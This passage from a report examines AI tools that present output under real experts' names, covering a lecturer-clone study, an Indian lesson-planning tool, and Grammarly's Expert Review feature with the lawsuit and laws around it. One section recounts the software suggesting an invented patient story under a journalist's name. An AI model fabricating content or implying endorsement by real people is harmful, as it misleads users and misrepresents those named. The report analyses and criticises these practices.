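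These findings come from stories about technology that most participants had never used. Managers also differ from outside experts because they can overrule workers. A worker who consults a manager's clone therefore largely wants to know what the manager will accept, and may care more about how accurately the clone represents the manager than about whether its advice is good. A teacher who consults a famous educator's clone has more reason to care whether the advice works, because the educator can't overrule her lesson plan.

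*Generative Lecture* (Jo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a working AI clone of a lecturer, with the lecturer's face and voice, that students could interrupt with questions during recorded lectures. Twelve students used the clone and also watched a lecture without it, during which they could use ChatGPT and search the web. They were more satisfied with the clone version but didn't learn significantly more. Their quiz scores rose by 48 points out of 100 with the clone and 51 without it.

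Jo and colleagues report that students felt small mistakes were more serious when they came from an instructor-like figure. This would be a problem for any tool that speaks as a real expert, but the evidence is thin. The finding summarises what participants said, and the researchers did not compare their reactions to the same mistake from an ordinary chatbot. They had also corrected some minor errors in advance. One of the inaccuracies they describe, an analogy that put ten people on a basketball court, may not be wrong, since each team has five players on the court.

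Comparing Gaube and colleagues' two samples of doctors gave a hint of the opposite, that people are more forgiving when they think a human made the mistake. Both could be true, because the students knew the clone was an AI and so may have expected more of it without feeling the sympathy they would have had for the lecturer.

Knowing the expert didn't persuade every student. One planned to keep using ChatGPT because it "knows me more" and explained things clearly. An AI that carries an expert's identity may therefore have to compete with an ordinary chatbot that has adapted to the user.

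The researchers also interviewed five university instructors, and three were uneasy about realistic copies. One feared that a clone might say something the instructor didn't believe. Another didn't want students to "100% trust the AI answer with my face". Four agreed that a visible face made the lectures more engaging, but some suggested labelling the clone as an AI or making it look like a cartoon or a robot. Their willingness to let AI answer questions depended on the subject. One thought ChatGPT was good enough for introductory programming, while another wanted to check its answers on more advanced material. Experts whose names and faces make a tool appealing may therefore want it to resemble them less than its developer does.

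### Teachers and AI lesson plans

Teachers have much more experience with AI lesson plans than with clones. In *Shiksha Copilot*, Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) studied a planning tool that 1,043 teachers used in government schools in Karnataka, India, between December 2024 and March 2025. The AI drafted plans based on the state's textbooks, and 23 curators (experienced teachers and student educators) reviewed them. Teachers then made their own editable copies.

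The researchers surveyed teachers before they received the tool and again three months later. One item asked whether they trusted AI recommendations as much as a fellow teacher's, and another asked whether they trusted them as much as an expert's. The paper's main results combine these answers with others, such as whether teachers would use AI in class, into a single trust score. Among the 406 teachers who completed both surveys, the average score was 5.41 out of 7 before and 5.45 afterwards, not a significant change. Teachers evidently felt positive about AI, but the combined score doesn't show whether they trusted it as much as a colleague or an expert.

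Even the separate answers would be hard to interpret. A teacher who distrusts both AI and experts could truthfully agree that she trusts AI as much as an expert. A teacher who trusts AI more than an expert might agree, or might disagree because she doesn't trust them equally. Asking teachers to rate their trust in each source separately would avoid this.

The software's logs show that teachers edited only 85 of the 5,542 plans they created, or 1.5%. Many of the 22 teachers whom Dennison and colleagues interviewed said that they adapted the plans in their heads, or combined them with ideas from colleagues and training sessions, without recording the changes. Teachers in Karnataka must also submit plans in a set format, and the tool was a quick way to produce this paperwork. The low editing rate is therefore weak evidence that teachers accepted the plans, since an unedited plan could have been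 a script for the lesson, a starting point, or a document that nobody used in class. The researchers didn't check teachers' accounts against their lessons, so the study doesn't show how common each use was.

Teachers overrode the AI mostly for reasons to do with their pupils. One maths teacher trusted it to choose examples suited to the region but not to deliver effective lessons, because "it doesn't know the background of my students". Material for beginners sometimes assumed skills that pupils were still learning. Newer teachers followed the written plans more closely than experienced ones, who often planned from memory. If these accounts are accurate, naming the expert behind the advice should make little difference where teachers most distrust AI, because the expert doesn't know their pupils either.

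The curators' work also shows how much the editing behind a claim of expert review can vary. In the English plans, some curators changed nothing, while one changed about 17% of the sections they reviewed. The amount changed varied more between curators than between subjects. Most changes were to formatting, so a curator who made few wasn't necessarily careless. The difference between languages was even larger, with curators changing 4% of sections in the English plans but 94% in the 26 Kannada plans the researchers examined, largely because the AI had translated them badly. The label "Reviewed by an expert teacher" would have been true of all these plans. Teachers could have learned more from a curator's name, but only if they knew how thoroughly that person worked.

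The only name on the plans was the teacher's. Teachers liked this because it gave them a sense of ownership and helped them show the authorities that they had created the plans. An experiment on source labels would probably have missed this use of a name, since it was meant to persuade the teacher's superiors. Those officials would usually have seen a teacher's name on a plan that an AI had drafted, a curator had reviewed and the teacher had not edited.

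## Products that put real experts' names on AI output, and the law

In August 2025, the writing assistant Grammarly began selling AI-written feedback under the names of authors, journalists and academics. Unlike the teachers in Karnataka, many of them did not know their names were being used. Grammarly withdrew the feature in March 2026, after some of those named had objected and on the same day that one of them sued.

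### What users of Expert Review saw

Grammarly sold a feature called Expert Review as part of a $12-a-month subscription. On a marketing page titled *Expert Review*, Grammarly compared the feature to "having trusted expert reviewers by your side". The experts named included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and people who had died, such as the astronomer Carl Sagan.

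The investigative journalist Julia Angwin, who brought the lawsuit, gives the fullest description of the screens in *Class Action Complaint* (Angwin, 2026). According to the complaint, the software displayed a message that it was "finding experts to review your piece", then one that read "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short summary of her career. Comments such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared beside the draft under her name. Clicking on one opened a longer suggestion, labelled as "inspired" by her, and a button inserted an example into the text.

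Nobody at Grammarly seems to have chosen the experts. In The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, Shishir Mehrotra, who runs Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, said the names came from popular language models. The software in effect prompted a model to name the people whose comments would be most useful for the draft, then to base feedback on their best-known work. The technology journalist Casey Newton tested the feature in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it* and found that he could only narrow the suggestions by topic, although the marketing page invited users to choose their experts. He had hoped to get advice from his own imitation, but it never appeared.

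Other details made the names look official. Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief and one of the people named, told Mehrotra that there were check marks beside the names. The *Expert Review* listing in Superhuman's online store carried the word "Verified". The label meant that people had reviewed the software for quality and support, but a customer could easily have thought it referred to the experts.

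Newton found a disclaimer from the company a few hundred words down a support page, stating that the references to experts didn't indicate any affiliation or endorsement. Mehrotra said that notices at the top and bottom of the panel also made clear that the company had no relationship with the people named. Newton complained that the name appeared in blue next to the draft with nothing beside it to show that an AI had written the comment. Both descriptions could be accurate, and many users may not have read notices that were further from the text than the name.

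### The advice and the objections

Some of the advice was harmless but dull. When Newton ran the feature on a colleague's report about a protest at OpenAI, it used the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, to suggest opening with "a chant echoing off glass towers". Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited*, a review for students and staff, found the suggestions "usually quite basic". For a philosophy paper on one of Plato's dialogues, the tool recommended adding a modern example.

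A more serious suggestion appeared under Angwin's name, for a news article about hospital websites sending private health information to Facebook. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, Angwin (2026) recounts that the software suggested replacing the first sentence with a story about "Laura", a patient it had made up. An investigative journalist would be very unlikely to recommend inventing a patient. Grammarly may have meant the story as an illustration of the technique, but clicking the button would have pasted it straight into the article.

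Patel read Mehrotra an edit attributed to Patel, about raising the stakes of a headline, and said he had never given advice like it in more than 15 years as an editor. Mehrotra didn't defend the edit and agreed that software can't work out how someone edits from their published articles. He said the experts would have to take part for such a feature to be good. This is a particularly hard version of the fidelity problem, because a finished article shows none of the drafts or the comments that improved them. But the examples come from critics who were looking for bad advice, so they don't show how often the feature misrepresented people.

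WIRED reported on the feature on 4 March 2026, according to Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, and The Verge then found many of its own current and former journalists among the names. Superhuman first let experts opt out by email, but to do so they had to know that the company was using their names. On 11 March, Mehrotra announced that the company was disabling the feature, and Angwin filed her lawsuit the same day. Patel suggested that the lawsuit had forced the decision. Mehrotra replied that the announcement came "well before" the lawsuit, but Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) puts the announcement earlier that day, so the two were only hours apart.

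Newton conceded that ordinary chatbots do something similar, because they will edit "the way Casey Newton would" if a user asks. For TechRadar's *‘The feature was not a good feature’*, the journalist Lance Ulanoff asked Google's Gemini to edit a story as Ulanoff, Patel and Stephen King would, and it complied each time. Grammarly differs in a way that matters for trust, because its subscribers asked for feedback and the software added a name, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for an imitation knows they are getting one.

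### Angwin's case and Superhuman's defence

Superhuman hasn't disputed that it used people's names without asking them, and Mehrotra apologised. Angwin alleges that the company used the names of hundreds of people, earned millions of dollars from subscriptions that included the feature, and designed the feature so that customers would believe the experts were involved. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the company used without consent. She is suing under New York and California law for damages, the company's profits from the feature, and a court order to stop the practice.

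Mehrotra argues that this was attribution, not impersonation. Each suggestion linked to a particular work by the person named, and he said writers generally want credit when somebody uses their ideas. He also said that the feature was used very little and that the claims are without merit.

The argument about attribution has some merit, since a writing guide can recommend Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* as a model of vivid scene-setting without his permission, and it has to name him to do so. But the feature went further and put his name on advice about a draft he had never seen. Angwin is suing over the commercial use of people's names without consent, a question Mehrotra left to the court. Patel pointed out that impersonation isn't the legal claim.

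The court doesn't seem to have publicly ruled on the claims in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). In June 2026, Law360's page for the case named John G. Koeltl as the judge and listed no coverage after the filing.

The court's decision won't establish how the names affected users' trust. Grammarly's marketing page quoted a customer who called the feature "a second set of expert eyes I can trust", but companies choose their testimonials. Mehrotra described the feature as "fairly buried", so its low usage isn't evidence that users distrusted the names. Superhuman has logs of users' interactions, which may become public through the lawsuit. If the logs record which suggestions users accepted, researchers could compare acceptance across names. However, the software chose each name to suit the draft, so any differences could be due to the kind of writing rather than the name.

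### Products that experts agreed to join

Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that he spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* to make a chatbot for Rebind, a company that sells guided conversations about great books. According to Kaag, the software uses this commentary word for word and credits it to him. He has a stake in the chatbot, and neither he nor the magazine gave figures for its accuracy or use.

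Even so, the design avoids several of Expert Review's problems. Kaag knew what his name would appear on, and he spoke about the book readers would ask about. Readers who see his actual words don't have to wonder whether the software has misrepresented him, although it could still pick a passage that doesn't answer their question. But such a tool can offer little about a book he hasn't discussed.

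Clinical reference works have named their authors for longer. UpToDate, which doctors use to look up treatments, lists each article's authors and editors and states how recently they checked the research, so doctors can see who is responsible for the article and whether it might be out of date. If an AI summarises the article, though, the article's authors have approved only the original.

The planning tools for teachers described earlier also use experts who agreed to take part, but mostly credit them as a group. This gives teachers less information about who stands behind a plan, but avoids the impression that one famous educator has considered their particular class.

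Superhuman now wants experts to join voluntarily. Mehrotra told The Verge that experts can already build their own agents for the company's store under a 70/30 revenue split, and that several have done so. Voluntary participation would address the objection about consent, and it might improve fidelity if experts explain how they edit and test the results. But an expert on a revenue share earns more when more people use her agent, so she has less reason to make it decline questions she can't answer well.

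### What the law restricts

An expert's consent settles some of the legal questions about her name but leaves others open.

| Law | What it restricts | Does the expert's consent settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| State rights of publicity | Commercial use of a person's identity without permission | Yes, within the terms she agreed to |
| US law on false endorsement | Use of a name that is likely to confuse people about her approval | Largely |
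| Federal Trade Commission rules | Deceptive endorsements | No |
| California's AB 489 | Implying that a licensed health professional is giving an AI's advice | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI without effective human oversight | No |

The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their identity. To win her claim under California common law, Angwin must show that Superhuman used her identity to its advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. A California statute also covers knowingly using someone's name in a product or to sell it, and New York requires written consent to use a living person's name for advertising or trade. Angwin doesn't have to prove that any customer was fooled, so a clear disclaimer would help users but might not defeat her claims.

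Two earlier cases suggest that courts will take such claims seriously. Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) describes a reality television contestant's suit against the maker of Reface, an app that uses AI to swap users' faces with celebrities'. A federal appeals court refused to end the case at an early stage. The trial judge had rejected the argument that federal copyright law displaced the claim, according to Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext*. Orrick (2022), in *Kellman et al v. Spokeo, Inc*, allowed a claim by people whose partial profiles a search website had used to advertise subscriptions, which makes that case closer to Angwin's in one respect. But both rulings only let the cases continue, and neither found the company liable.

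False endorsement claims fall under the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law, and depend on whether the use of a name is likely to confuse people about the person's involvement or approval. Angwin hasn't made this claim. If she had, the lawyers might have commissioned a survey showing some people the screens with her name and others a version without it, because courts often consider such surveys. The results would have come closer to measuring what users believed than anything in the current case.

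The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, publishes EndorsementGuides that explain how it applies the general ban on deceptive practices. The guides define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to think reflects the views of someone other than the advertiser. An expert who endorses a product must have relevant expertise and must have used that expertise to evaluate the product. A comment like "Sharpen the opening" probably isn't an endorsement, because it recommends an edit rather than Grammarly itself. An advertisement saying that a maths educator recommends a lesson-planning tool would be an endorsement, and it would be deceptive if she had only skimmed a few plans. The FTC also has a binding rule, in force since October 2024, against fake reviews and testimonials, including celebrity testimonials that misrepresent whether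 the person used the product.

California's AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, is the most specific of these laws. It extends existing bans on falsely claiming a healthcare licence to cover companies that develop or deploy AI. Their products and advertising may not use titles or phrases that imply AI advice comes from a licensed person. Professional licensing boards can enforce the law. Presenting a chatbot as "Dr Johnson" could break it even if a real Dr Johnson had agreed, because her licence doesn't extend to software. A truthful statement that she reviewed the underlying article seems less risky, as long as it doesn't suggest that she is advising the patient. The law doesn't cover teachers or editors.

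The EU AI Act addresses the problem by focusing on the person who uses the advice. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires developers to make human oversight possible, including by helping overseers stay aware of what the article calls "automation bias". In education, the high-risk uses include deciding who gets a place on a course, evaluating learning outcomes and detecting cheating in exams. A system that marks students' work would probably count as high-risk, but one that only suggests lesson activities to a teacher probably wouldn't.

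These duties won't apply to such uses until 2 December 2027, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Article 14 doesn't mention experts' names, but if a name makes teachers less likely to check a recommended mark, a developer who adds one will find it harder to comply.

### Who answers for a bad suggestion

If a reporter had clicked the button and her newspaper had published the story about Laura, four parties might have been held responsible for it: the reporter, the newspaper, Superhuman and Angwin.

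The reporter would be accountable first, to her editor and readers. She knew she hadn't spoken to any such patient, and Angwin's name on the suggestion would be a poor excuse. Grammarly told users that AI generated the suggestions and that they should decide whether each one fit. That is reasonable to expect when the user can easily see the problem, but much less so when she consulted an expert because she couldn't judge the advice herself.

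The newspaper would be responsible for what it published, and employers are generally liable for mistakes staff make in the course of their work. It would also have had some control beforehand if it had bought the subscription or encouraged reporters to use the tool. Times Higher Education notes that many universities pay for Grammarly and direct students to it. The University of Birmingham's published guidance on using Grammarly didn't mention Expert Review. An institution that approves a tool can easily miss a feature the developer adds later.

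Superhuman had the most control, because it built the feature, put the names on the advice and could withdraw it for everyone. Whether it would have to compensate the newspaper is less clear, and would depend on the contract, the company's promises and how a court treated bad advice from software. Angwin's lawsuit won't resolve this, because it concerns harm to the people named, not to users.

Angwin had no part in the advice, and it is hard to see how she could be legally responsible for it. But she argues in her complaint that a user who got a bad grade or a poor evaluation after following the advice could still blame her. That is a prediction, not a documented case, but it fits the experiments in which a mistake lowered people's ratings of a human expert more consistently than their ratings of the AI working with that expert.

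Her position would be different if she had licensed her name. An expert who builds an agent, tests it and takes a share of the revenue can fairly be expected to answer for faults she should have found. Under the FTC's guides, endorsers may also be liable for claims they know or should know are deceptive. Before agreeing, she would need to know whether she can inspect the advice and remove her name quickly, and who pays if somebody sues.

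In medicine, a specialist's name on an AI tool would do little to reduce the liability of a doctor who follows its advice, because the doctor examined the patient and made the decision. In the United States, malpractice claims usually depend on a doctor-patient relationship, which the specialist wouldn't normally have with a patient she had never heard of. The name might still reassure the doctor, as a colleague's name reassured the cybersecurity analyst, even though no one else has agreed to share the risk.

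Employers can't leave all the responsibility to their staff either. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, organisations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A school could meet that requirement on paper by naming an experienced teacher, but experience didn't stop the Greek teachers from leaving wrong marks in place. For the oversight to work, the school would also have to give her time to check the marks and make them easy to change.

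In Fast Company's *Grammarly is being sued for mimmicking experts without consent*, the lawyer Vered Zlaikha advises companies, before they introduce an AI tool, to ask what contractual protection they have and who is responsible if somebody sues. The magazine also asked Angwin's lawyer whether organisations that had used Expert Review were at legal risk, and he declined to say.
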